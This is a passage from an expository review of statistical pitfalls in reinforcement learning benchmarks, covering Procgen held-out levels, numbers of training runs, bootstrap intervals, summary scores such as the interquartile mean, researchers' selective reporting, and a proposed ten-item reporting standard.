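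A difference above the reference is harder to interpret. The calculation treats the 40 episodes as independent, but each trained agent contributes eight of them. Suppose each run of a method has a one-half chance of learning to solve a given level, and the trained agent then either always solves it or never does. Two groups of five runs of the same method would differ by about 25 points on an average level, far above the reference of 8.9. A large difference shows that the trained agents differ, but the methods may be equally good. Comparing two groups of runs of the same method would provide a better reference, but would require more training.

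The statistical tests in such comparisons also cover different sources of variation. Gilewicz and colleagues resample the levels to compute an interval for the mean difference. This interval indicates how much the result depends on the test set, but it treats the five runs as fixed. Their t-tests compare the runs' averages and treat the levels as fixed. With 2,048 levels and only five runs, variation between runs is the larger concern, so the t-tests are the better basis for claims about methods.

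### Which levels the headline should describe

The mean over random levels is the natural main result to report for Procgen because it estimates the quantity the benchmark defines. It is also the easiest to estimate precisely, since each episode can use a new level, whereas estimating CVaR takes several episodes per level. But averages can hide differences between easy and hard levels, as the MATH results showed.

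The mean is least informative when agents solve nearly every level. Suppose two agents succeed on 98% and 97% of levels, and all their failures fall within the worst 5%. Their success rates on those worst levels are then 60% and 40%. Results in single-robot JaxNav roughly followed this pattern. CVaR is the right measure for a paper that claims robustness, and reporting it at several values of α prevents researchers from choosing the one that favours their method.

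CVaR does not always add much to the average. On four of the five robots that Gilewicz and colleagues tested, every method in the leading group on the worst quarter of levels was also in the leading group on average. CVaR also becomes uninformative when agents fail often. On Go2's full-difficulty levels, no method had a worst-quarter success rate above 2.1%.

Reporting results by difficulty can reveal differences that the other two measures miss. On the robot Go1, domain randomization with easy levels and the terrain curriculum were almost equal at a difficulty of 0.25, both on average and on the worst quarter (60.4% and 60.9%). The terrain curriculum led by 4 points at a difficulty of 0.5 and by 6 points at full difficulty. CVaR could not show this because it uses only levels that are in the test.

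Rutherford and colleagues repeated their CVaR test on 10,000 easier levels, with at most half the usual maximum number of obstacles. SFL kept its advantage in JaxNav, but the methods performed very similarly in Minigrid, which suggests that SFL's advantage there depends on complicated mazes.

Both studies had a generator setting that controls difficulty, but Procgen offers only easy and hard modes, so researchers who want finer groups have to sort levels by how well some agent does on them. Sorting by the results of a method in the comparison brings back the selection bias. If PPO and a new method both solve every level half the time, and the levels are sorted by PPO's results over four episodes each, then PPO averages 0.19 in those episodes on the lowest quarter of levels, while the new method averages 0.50. A paper could report this as a 31-point gain on levels where PPO struggles, although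 both methods have the same success rate on every level. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the levels with a separate reference agent, or by using one set of PPO episodes to sort the levels and another to score PPO.

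## Training runs, summary scores and selective reporting

With thousands of test levels, as in the study of walking robots, most of the remaining uncertainty in a score comes from the training runs. Papers typically include three to ten runs of each method. There are several reasonable ways to combine those runs into a score for each game and one score for the suite. A method can therefore outscore others because its few runs were lucky, or because the paper combined them in a way that favors it.

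### Comparing an algorithm with itself

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance events in training such as the initial weights. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers averaged only their best runs.

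Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single striking split doesn't show how common the problem is. Colas and colleagues measured this by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and testing whether the groups differed. The tests were meant to give false alarms 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test gave them slightly more often than that, and a test based on the bootstrap, a resampling method explained below, gave them about 10% of the time. In one of their examples, both tests found a significant difference (p = 0.031 for the t-test) between two sets of five runs from the same implementation of DDPG, a standard algorithm for controlling robots.

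Using too few runs can also hide real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and a t-test was inconclusive (p = 0.1). They calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs each and 19% with ten. When they used ten runs each, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0037).

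A common approximation for the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If σ is 0.10 on Procgen's normalized scale, detecting a difference of 0.025 in a single game takes about 250 runs. The average over 16 equally noisy games has a standard deviation of only 0.10/√16 = 0.025, so detecting the same difference there takes about 16 runs. But researchers have to estimate σ from a few early runs, and the estimate is often too low. In one calculation by Colas and colleagues, the correct number was 17 runs, but an unlucky estimate from five early runs would have suggested 7.

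### One hundred runs on 26 Atari games

The most influential study of this problem is *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). It used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 Atari games. Most papers on the benchmark had reported three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five recent methods 100 times on every game, and scored each run on 100 episodes after training. These runs and some additional ones took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

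Papers on this benchmark usually rescale scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then average the runs for each game and report the median across games, since one very high score can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets from their 100 runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published ones were far above or below the expected median for that number of runs. Published scores favoured OTR over DER (both based on Rainbow), but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better.

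They also tested how many runs it takes to detect an improvement of known size, by comparing one method with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. When they compared medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

The median score across games is also biased when each game has only a few runs, so its errors do not cancel out over many papers. Suppose a method always scores 0.2 in one game and 0.6 in another, while in a third game each run scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is either 0.2 or 0.6, which is 0.4 on average. With five runs, it is 0.46 on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that the expected median for a method called SPR differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, compared with SPR's lead of 0.08 over one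 of its rivals.

### The best score during training

Some of the differences between published Atari scores came from the scoring rule. The published scores for a method called CURL were each agent's highest from ten tests during training, while other papers reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method, DER, by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL's published result. DER was therefore probably the better method, although the published scores had suggested the opposite.

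The paper on another method, SUNRISE, reported the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER using a dummy setting that had no effect on training, and this selection alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement. Picking a checkpoint by its test score causes the same bias. Here it makes each game's score about 0.82σ too high, where σ is the standard deviation between runs, and averaging over games does not reduce it.

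One defence of reporting the best run is that a user could also train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this is a different method, "train N times and select", and that testing it requires repeating the whole procedure several times. It also takes N times as much training, so competing methods should get the same amount.

### Intervals and summary numbers

Agarwal and colleagues accept that most researchers can afford only a few runs, and propose better ways to report them. The first is an interval around the suite score, which they calculate with a stratified bootstrap:

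1. For each game separately, draw runs at random from the available ones, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original experiment.
2. Calculate the suite score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Every resample includes all the games, so the interval estimates how much the score would change with new runs on the same games. The interval would be much wider if it also accounted for the choice of games.

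The bootstrap resamples the available runs as if they were all the runs that could have happened, which is a poor assumption with three runs of one game. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the "95% interval" extends from the lowest run to the highest. If runs are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, all three fall on the same side in 25% of experiments. The interval then misses the true mean, which should happen only 5% of the time.

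Bootstrap confidence intervals are more accurate when games are combined, because there are more scores to resample. In tests with DER, Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for the suite score were reasonably accurate with 5 to 10 runs per game, while intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs. Colas and colleagues, who studied single tasks, similarly advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

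Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as the suite score. This is the average of the scores from all runs on all games after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. For example, the IQM of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 5 is 0.5, the average of the middle four scores.

| Summary | Value | Scores that determine it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.99 | all eight |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
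| Interquartile mean | 0.50 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 |

The mean is almost 1 because of a single score, while the median does not reflect the size of six scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the two. On Atari, it gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median and was far less biased.

The IQM can also hide complete failures. If a method failed in four of Procgen's 16 games, the IQM might discard exactly those scores, which matter most to someone who wants a method that works everywhere. The mean is also less vulnerable to outliers on Procgen than on Atari, because Procgen's normalized returns rarely exceed 1, while some methods score above 50 in a single Atari game. The case for the IQM is therefore weaker on Procgen, and Cobbe and colleagues' choice of the mean remains reasonable.

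A performance profile avoids choosing a single number. It is a curve that gives, for every possible score τ, the share of runs that scored higher:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σ<sub>games</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>runs</sub> [1 if the run's score is above τ, otherwise 0]

Here M is the number of games and N is the number of runs per game. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method has the better mean, median and IQM. Often the curves cross, and which method ranks higher then depends on the summary score. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above a score of 2, but Rainbow's curve was higher at lower scores.

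The probability of improvement measures how often a run of a new method beats a run of an old one. For each game, it compares every run of the new method with every run of the old method and takes the share of pairs the new method wins, counting ties as half. If the new method's two runs score 0.5 and 0.7 and the old method's score 0.4 and 0.6, the new method wins three of the four pairs, or 75%. The published number is the average of these shares over all games.

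### Six methods on Procgen

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to existing easy-mode results for six methods on all 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. The methods were PPO, PLR, UCB-DrAC, MixReg (which blends training examples), and PPG and IDAAC (which both separate policy training from value-network training). They calculated the probability of improvement for each published claim that one of these methods beats another. Many of the claimed improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70%, and the probability for UCB-DrAC over PLR was between 40 and 50%.

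These percentages are easy to misread. They do not give the probability that one method is better on average. A value of 60% means that in a randomly chosen game, a random run of the new method has a 60% chance of beating a random run of the old one. Very different situations can produce similar values:

- The new method always wins in 9 games and always loses in 7, which gives 56%.
- The new method has a small advantage in every game. If scores are normally distributed, a lead of 0.36 standard deviations gives 60%.

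In the second case the improvement is real, and enough runs would confirm it. A value of 60% is therefore evidence that an improvement is small or inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the improvement is due to chance. The result for UCB-DrAC is more damaging, because a value below 50% means that PLR's runs won at least as often. Even then, UCB-DrAC could have a higher mean if its wins were by larger margins than its losses.

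The re-analysis shows that a ranked list of average scores makes the differences between these methods look more consistent than they are. It cannot show whether the original papers had too few runs, because it used ten runs for every method.

### Scores relative to PPO

Several of these papers divided each method's return by PPO's return in the same game and then averaged over games. This PPO-normalized score is easy to understand, because 1.2 means 20% more than PPO. It can also reverse a ranking. Here are invented returns for two methods in two games, using Procgen's easy-mode constants of 1 and 40 for BigFish and 5 and 10 for CoinRun:

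| | BigFish | CoinRun | PPO-normalized mean | Mean on Procgen's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Method A | 8 | 8 | **1.50** | 0.39 |
| Method B | 4 | 9.5 | 1.09 | **0.49** |

Method A's PPO-normalized mean is (8/4 + 8/8)/2 = 1.50. On Procgen's scale, its mean is (7/39 + 3/5)/2 = 0.39. A doubles PPO's return in BigFish, but this gain is only a tenth of the range between Procgen's two constants for the game. B's gain in CoinRun is 30% of that game's range but adds little to its PPO-normalized mean.

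The PPO scale gives the most weight to games that PPO plays badly. In this example, a perfect agent would score 10/8 = 1.25 in CoinRun but 40/4 = 10 in BigFish. One or two such games can dominate the average, as Agarwal and colleagues found in the published Procgen results. Chance variation in PPO's runs also affects other methods' scores. If PPO had averaged 3 in BigFish instead of 4, method A's score would have risen from 1.50 to 1.83 without any change in A's play.

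Agarwal and colleagues recommend Procgen's own scale, which also works for methods that aren't based on PPO. This seems right for a suite score, because the constants don't change from paper to paper. But a reader who mainly wants to know how much a method adds to PPO may prefer the ratio for a single game.

### Other choices that can change the winner

Researchers make several more decisions between finishing their runs and printing a result:

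- **Which games to include.** Suppose two equally good methods have three runs per game, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. If the paper reports only the 8 games out of 16 where the new method did best, the new method will lead by about 0.06 on average.
- **How much weight each game gets.** Equal weights are usual but not neutral, because a suite with four mazes rewards skill at mazes four times.
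- **Which checkpoint to score.** Researchers can use the last checkpoint, the best one or an average over several. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of agents based on deep Q-learning still fluctuated near the end of training, with a typical standard deviation of 5 to 21 points. Scoring only the last checkpoint made the runs look more different from one another, though the proposed method still beat the deep Q-learning agents it was compared with.
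- **Whether to emphasize the held-out return or the gap.** A paper could have presented Garcin and colleagues' rule with the smallest gap as either the best or the worst of those they tested.

A competition on Procgen in 2020 shows how much the weights can matter. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe how the organizers scored programs that teams had submitted. The organizers trained each program from scratch, both on public Procgen games and on new games that participants had never seen. The weights changed from round to round:

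| Round | Public games | Weight of each | Hidden games | Weight of each | Total weight of hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Round 2 | 6 | 1/12 | 4 | 1/8 | 50% |
| Final | 16 | 1/20 | 4 | 1/20 | 20% |

Under the Round 2 weights, a program that averages 0.60 on public games and 0.30 on hidden ones would lose, 0.45 to 0.46, to one that averages 0.50 and 0.42. Under the final weights, it would win, 0.54 to 0.48. The organizers had a good reason to give hidden games extra weight early on, because they wanted to encourage teams to submit training code instead of only experimenting with the public games. The same formula applied to every team, so no team could pick the weights that suited it.

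The final had two tracks, both of which allowed 8 million training steps per game. The generalization track limited training to 200 levels, while the learning-speed track had no limit on levels and tested how quickly a program learned. The team MSRL came second in the generalization track and seventh in the learning-speed track, while João Schapke, who competed alone, came eighth and second. Either competitor could have truthfully reported only a second place, though the results are not a clean comparison of methods because teams could enter different programs in the two tracks.

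Each program had three trials per track, and its final score was the best of the three. This favours inconsistent programs. If two programs both average 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.03 between trials, their best of three will average about 0.51 and 0.53. In the generalization track, the fourth-place program scored 0.494 and the fifth 0.490, so this rule could easily have decided their order. The winner's lead of 0.08 is much harder to explain this way.

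### Selection with and without intent

Selective reporting means that whether a result appears in the paper depends on how it turned out. In the clearest case, a researcher calculates the mean, the median and the PPO-normalized score, sees that the new method leads on only one of them, and deliberately reports only that one. Other deliberate cases are averaging only the best runs without saying so and leaving out a game because the method lost there.

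Selective reporting is perhaps more often unintentional. Suppose a researcher plans to report the mean over 16 games, but the new method collapses in one of them. The researcher looks for a cause, finds a plausible technical fault and excludes the game. If PPO had collapsed instead, the researcher might not have looked for a fault, and the game would have stayed in. The researcher can truthfully report calculating only one score, but that score is still biased because the decision to exclude the game depended on the results.

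Both kinds of selection raise the chance of a false positive. If a researcher could choose among five independent tests of two equally good methods, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. With ten tests, it would be 40%. Real choices overlap, since the mean and the IQM use the same runs, so the true inflation is smaller. It is hard to estimate for unplanned choices, because nobody knows how many alternatives the researcher would have considered.

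An interval does not solve this problem because it covers chance variation between runs, not the choice of what to calculate. Keshari recommends that researchers specify their tests before the analysis. If readers can check the plan, this rules out most flexibility, deliberate or not. Agarwal and colleagues ask researchers to publish the scores of all runs. Researchers can still choose which summaries to report, but anyone can then calculate the others. The published scores do not reveal runs or games that the researchers never released.

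### Whether intervals need 100 runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that better statistics cannot make comparisons based on a few runs reliable. They tested eight algorithms on 14 small classic tasks, such as balancing a pole and crossing a grid. These tasks need little computation, so they ran every algorithm about 334,000 times on each one and treated the results as the true scores. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets of each size, from 10 to 1,000 runs, and checked how often bootstrap intervals contained the true scores.

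With equal weights for all tasks, the intervals failed too often in small datasets. The paper gives two different thresholds for when they become reliable, 50 runs in one place and more than 100 in another, but concludes that researchers should not trust them with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. Even then, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless one algorithm was clearly ahead.

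Agarwal and colleagues considered 5 to 10 runs enough for a suite score, but they applied a different standard. They checked one interval at a time, while Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, as a full ranking needs. If eight independent intervals are each correct 95% of the time, all of them are correct only 66% of the time.

To compensate, Jordan and colleagues divided the permitted 5% error by the number of algorithms times the number of tasks, which leaves 0.05/(8 × 14), or about 0.04%, for each interval. The bootstrap then has to estimate how often extremely rare results occur, and ten runs contain almost no information about that. Some of their algorithms also use randomly drawn learning rates, so their runs probably vary more than those of a tuned Procgen agent.

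The 100-run figure should therefore not be applied directly to a paper that compares one new method with PPO on 16 games. The evidence from Agarwal and colleagues is more relevant to such a paper, although it comes from Atari and neither study tested held-out levels. The objection is much stronger against leaderboards that rank many similar methods. It also applies to claims about single games, where even Agarwal and colleagues found that 20 runs may be too few.

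Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should make weaker claims from benchmarks and do more experiments that explain how an algorithm works. Of the 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers they found at a major conference in 2022, 91% compared performance and 35% included an explanatory experiment. Rutherford and colleagues' check of which levels the curriculum methods had stored is a good example of what such experiments can add. Explanatory experiments don't always take less computation, however. Jordan and colleagues ran each of their demonstrations 100 times, in a small maze.

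There seems to be no direct rebuttal of this paper. An earlier version of its argument asked for 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task, and Agarwal and colleagues replied that they wanted methods usable with a handful of runs. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) takes up the call for explanatory experiments but still recommends confidence intervals and full distributions of returns. The two positions are compatible, because an interval from ten runs may be somewhat too narrow but is still more informative than an average without one.

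### How much each additional run helps

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, provide recent data on the number of runs. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which agents must earn rewards while staying within a safety limit. It runs entirely on graphics cards, fast enough for the researchers to train eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks. They measured the half-width of the 95% interval around a method's average score, as a percentage of that average:

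| Runs | Average half-width |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five runs as small, and use ten runs for their main results. Five runs are still few. If two methods have similar averages and each has a half-width of 22%, the half-width for their difference is about 22% × √2 = 31%, so a 20% improvement could easily be due to chance. The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the task. With ten runs, the half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

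On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who stopped after three runs would have seen no sign that anything was wrong. This is a good reason to choose the number of runs in advance instead of adding runs until the interval looks small enough.

These measurements cover the width of the intervals, not how often they contain the true score. CRAX also has no separate set of held-out levels, so the percentages may not carry over to Procgen. More runs don't make a comparison fair, either. In the same study, changing one PPO setting raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of a method that had been beating them. Twenty runs with the original setting would have made the estimates precise without correcting the ranking.

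Researchers in 2026 use very different numbers of runs, depending mainly on how much compute each run takes. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) uses 350 runs per condition for small tasks that need no neural network, and 50 for those that do. On Procgen, ten runs of one method on all 16 games would take about 480 GPU-hours in easy mode and 3,840 in hard mode, and 100 runs would take ten times as much.

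Training language models as agents is expensive enough that three runs are common. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two training methods on three benchmarks, with three runs each. Its bootstrap intervals resample the runs first and then the test tasks within each run, so they do not treat many answers from one model as independent evidence. All three intervals exclude zero, but the paper acknowledges that intervals from three runs are only approximate and relies more on the direction of the results. The new method won all nine comparisons, which would happen about once in 500 times if the two methods were equally good. That is decent evidence that the new method is better on these benchmarks, though the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

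## A reporting standard

Researchers have proposed rules for reporting reinforcement learning results since well before Procgen. Five proposals together cover most of the problems a published score can have, but none is enough for a benchmark with held-out levels.

### Five existing proposals

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed evaluation rules for Atari, where papers had tested agents in different ways and then compared the scores directly. They recommended choosing an algorithm's settings on a few games and testing the algorithm on the others. The training budget should be measured in frames instead of episodes, they argued, because better agents often survive longer and would otherwise get more practice. They also recommended reporting the average return over the most recent training episodes, ideally at several points in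 training. In their own results, they averaged the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

Machado and colleagues also added randomness to the games, because Atari games are deterministic and a program can do well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. One such program, the Brute, averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, while a deep Q-learning agent averaged 3,501. Their method, "sticky actions", gives the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 308, while the learning agent's fell only to 3,123. Procgen doesn't need sticky actions to expose this kind of memorization, because a memorized sequence rarely works on a new level.

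*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a checklist that the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019. Authors had to state whether their paper included, for example, a clear description of the algorithm, the range of settings they tried, error bars and code. The checklist is for all of machine learning, so it has no items on levels or action rules.

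In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give the broadest advice, which is to consider both random and oracle references. One of them had once submitted a paper on an agent that played the card game hearts, comparing it with human players and the best search program. A reviewer objected that the scores were still hard to interpret and asked for games against a random player.

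The other two proposals are Agarwal et al.'s statistical tools and Keshari's conditions for a trustworthy generalization gap. A dash in the table means the proposal has no specific rule on that point.

| | Machado and colleagues | NeurIPS checklist | Agarwal and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues | Keshari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | separate games for tuning and testing | data splits | – | – | held-out levels |
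| Low reference | – | – | published constants | random policy | random floor on both level sets |
| High reference | – | – | published constants | oracle | – |
| Policy to score | recent training episodes, at several points | – | same procedure for all methods | depends on the question | fixed checkpoint, stated action rule |
| Tuning | on the tuning games only | settings tried | – | equal effort for all methods | – |
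| Uncertainty | – | error bars | intervals over all games | intervals for paired differences | tests corrected for the number of games |
| Fixed in advance | – | – | – | hypothesis and setup | tests |
| Published data | learning curves | code | every run | – | – |

The proposals differ on which policy to score. Machado and colleagues advised against a separate test after training because they wanted agents to perform well while learning. Their average over recent training episodes also penalizes an agent whose performance collapses late. Keshari wants to score a fixed checkpoint, which is better for Procgen because other researchers can retest it. Also testing a few earlier checkpoints, at steps chosen in advance, would keep most of the benefit of the Atari rule.

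Researchers also disagree about significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because a p-value reduces the evidence to a yes or a no, and because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. Keshari relies on them. Patterson and colleagues prefer an interval for the difference between two methods, which also indicates how large the difference might be. An interval seems the best default, and researchers can widen it when they make many comparisons.

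The advice on the number of runs differs as well. Agarwal and colleagues designed their tools for 3 to 10 runs per game, while Patterson and colleagues call averages over 3 or 5 runs risky in most cases. Patterson and colleagues' example is deep Q-learning in PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of runs fail badly. The chance that 10 runs include no failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and when that happens, both the average and its interval look too good. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals.

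These two views suit different claims. If 5% of runs failed, the 160 runs used to compute an average over 16 games would almost certainly include some failures, but the ten runs used to support a claim about one game might not. Patterson and colleagues also warn that the interquartile mean can hide failed runs, and consider it most useful for collections of games.

### The standard

The standard below combines these proposals and adds what they leave out. Its compute estimates are for Procgen's easy mode, where one run on one game takes about 3 GPU-hours.

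1. **Describe the test levels.** Give the generator, the difficulty mode, the time limit, the seeds used for training, tuning and testing, and any feature that the test changes. Otherwise readers may mistake success on new seeds for success on new kinds of level. This takes a few lines of text.
2. **Print the training and held-out returns next to the gap.** A weak agent can have a small gap, and the two returns reveal this. Researchers already have these numbers, so the cost is zero.
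3. **Measure a random floor and an observation-free baseline on both level sets,** with the same code that tests the agent. This keeps readers from mistaking chance or blind play for skill. The floor takes minutes. The blind policy takes an extra training run per game, or 48 GPU-hours for all 16 games. However, a blind policy without memory is just a list of 15 action probabilities. If the maintainers of a benchmark published that list for each game, everyone else could test it on their own levels in minutes.
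4. **Name the kind of oracle.** State what it has that the agent lacks, or that there is no oracle. Otherwise readers may take a score that an agent could beat for an upper limit. A maximum worked out from the rules costs no computing, while a trained oracle needs at least one more run per game.
5. **State the action rule and the checkpoint,** use the same ones on both level sets, and report the other action rule as a second result. This prevents comparisons between different kinds of policy and stops a lucky checkpoint from becoming the headline. It takes minutes of extra testing.
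6. **Match the comparison methods.** Give them the same network, the same number of steps and the same number of settings to try, and print the computing time of each method. Otherwise a new idea can get the credit for a larger network or better tuning. This is often the most expensive item, since trying six settings with three runs each takes 54 GPU-hours per game for every method.
7. **Report the seeds and the numbers of levels, episodes and runs.** Without them, readers can't tell how much of a result could be luck, and other researchers can't repeat the test. Reporting is free and extra test levels take minutes, but one more run on all 16 games takes 48 GPU-hours.
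8. **Give intervals for the held-out return, the gap and the difference between methods,** and state whether they cover variation between runs, between levels or both. This guards against presenting a chance difference as an improvement. The calculation takes seconds once the runs exist.
9. **Report every game and publish the score of every run,** including runs that failed. This prevents selective reporting and lets readers calculate other summary scores. Publishing the scores takes little work, but running 16 games instead of four quadruples the computing cost.
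10. **Fix the main metric, the number of runs and the statistical tests before training,** and report any later change. Otherwise researchers can choose, even without meaning to, the analysis that favours their method. This takes about a page of writing.

Readers will find item 6 the hardest to check. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison in which soft actor-critic (SAC) beat DDPG on Half-Cheetah, using 30 runs instead of the original five. When they followed the procedure described in the SAC paper, SAC's average was lower than the published one. It matched only when they began training with 10,000 random steps, which some examples in the released code included but the paper did not mention.

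The published curves also varied less between runs than those of Patterson and colleagues, who came close to that low variation only by keeping the best five of their 30 runs. This doesn't show that the original researchers did the same. When Patterson and colleagues used better settings for DDPG and left out the random steps for both methods, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Readers could not have learned any of this from the scores in the original paper.

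### FruitBot at 25 million steps

Keshari's results for FruitBot after 25 million steps are an example of mostly complete reporting. The returns in the table are averages over six runs.

| Item | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test levels | easy mode, same generator; 200 training levels, 100 held-out levels from seed 1000 | seeds of the training levels |
| 2. Returns and gap | training 26.88, held-out 20.96, gap 5.92 | – |
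| 3. Low references | random floor −2.43 on training levels, −2.66 on held-out levels | observation-free baseline on these levels |
| 4. Oracle | none; R_max of 32.4 taken from the Procgen paper | any high reference measured on these levels |
| 5. Action rule and checkpoint | final checkpoint, sampled actions; with greedy actions, training 28.25, held-out 22.79, gap 5.46 | – |
| 6. Comparison methods | two networks with the same settings and steps | separate tuning for each network, computing time |
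| 7. Sample sizes | six runs, three per network; 384 episodes per run and level set, in three seeded draws | results with other sets of training levels |
| 8. Intervals | 5.28 to 6.70 for the gap | interval for the held-out return, variation from the choice of levels |
| 9. Games and runs | three games at this budget | the other 13 games, scores of individual runs |
| 10. Fixed in advance | tests, metrics and corrections | a plan from before any results |

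These FruitBot agents learned something that carries over to new levels. They score 29.3 points above random play on training levels and 23.6 above it on held-out levels, so they keep about 81% of their advantage. Unlike in Heist, subtracting the floors barely changes the gap, which is 5.69 afterward, but a reader could not know that if the floors were not reported.

The stricter reference, a score for play without observations, has been published for FruitBot but not for Keshari's own levels. The published score is −1.5, far below the agents' 20.96. On Procgen's normalized scale, the agents score 0.84 on training levels and 0.66 on held-out ones. An observation-free baseline on Keshari's levels would be unlikely to change the conclusion, so its absence matters much less here than in CoinRun or Dodgeball.

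Greedy actions raise the held-out return by 1.83 points but reduce the gap by only 0.46. Comparing a greedy score with another paper's sampled one could therefore create a false improvement of almost 2 points.

The six runs combine two networks. With greedy actions, the standard network averaged 23.79 on held-out levels and the multi-scale network averaged 21.79. A conventional interval based on the published standard error would put the pooled held-out return between about 20.0 and 21.9, but it would not account for the choice of levels.

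In the shorter runs, of 8 million steps, agents averaged 24.10 on training levels and 22.89 on held-out ones. Agents trained for 25 million steps scored higher on training levels but almost 2 points lower on held-out ones. The drop is about 3.5 times its standard error, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain it. The gap between training and held-out scores grew from 1.22 to 5.92, and about 40% of that increase comes from the drop on held-out levels.

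More training may have led the agents to memorize at the expense of general skill. But the longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, as on Heist, so either change could be responsible. Testing several checkpoints from the same long runs would help separate the two explanations.

The last row of the table also needs care because Keshari wrote the analysis plan after a first look at the 8-million-step results, and therefore calls the study a "pre-specified confirmatory re-analysis" rather than a preregistration. The choice of test affected one of the counts. Greedy agents failed to beat the floor in three games under a simpler rule, but under the planned test they were significantly below it in two games and the results for two others became inconclusive. Keshari published both results, as researchers who change their analysis should do under item 10.

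### Objections

#### Cost

A standard can shut out groups with little computing power. Agarwal and colleagues mention that five runs on more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days under the usual protocol. For Procgen's easy mode, five runs each of PPO and one new method on all 16 games take 480 GPU-hours, not counting tuning.

Most of the ten items add almost nothing to that. Runs, games and tuning take the most computing, and the standard doesn't set a minimum for any of them. It requires researchers to report what they did and to limit their claims accordingly. Patterson and colleagues are stricter and argue that a lack of computing power never excuses an incomplete experiment, because researchers can choose an environment that needs less of it. They are right that a thorough study of a small task is better than a careless study of a large one. But a small group can follow this advice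 only if reviewers accept small tasks, and Patterson and colleagues complain that reviewers often dismiss them as too easy.

#### Ritual

Authors can fill in a checklist without changing how they work, and results from the 2019 NeurIPS checklist give some reason to worry about this. Authors answered that error bars were not applicable for 36% of submitted papers, although only 9% of papers had theory as their main subject. About 40% of authors stated that they had provided code with the first version. Reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code.

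Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper, and Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% to almost 75% in a year, but the conference had also adopted a policy of expecting code, so the checklist may not have caused the increase. Pineau and colleagues point to better evidence from medicine, where a checklist for clinical trials led to more complete reports.

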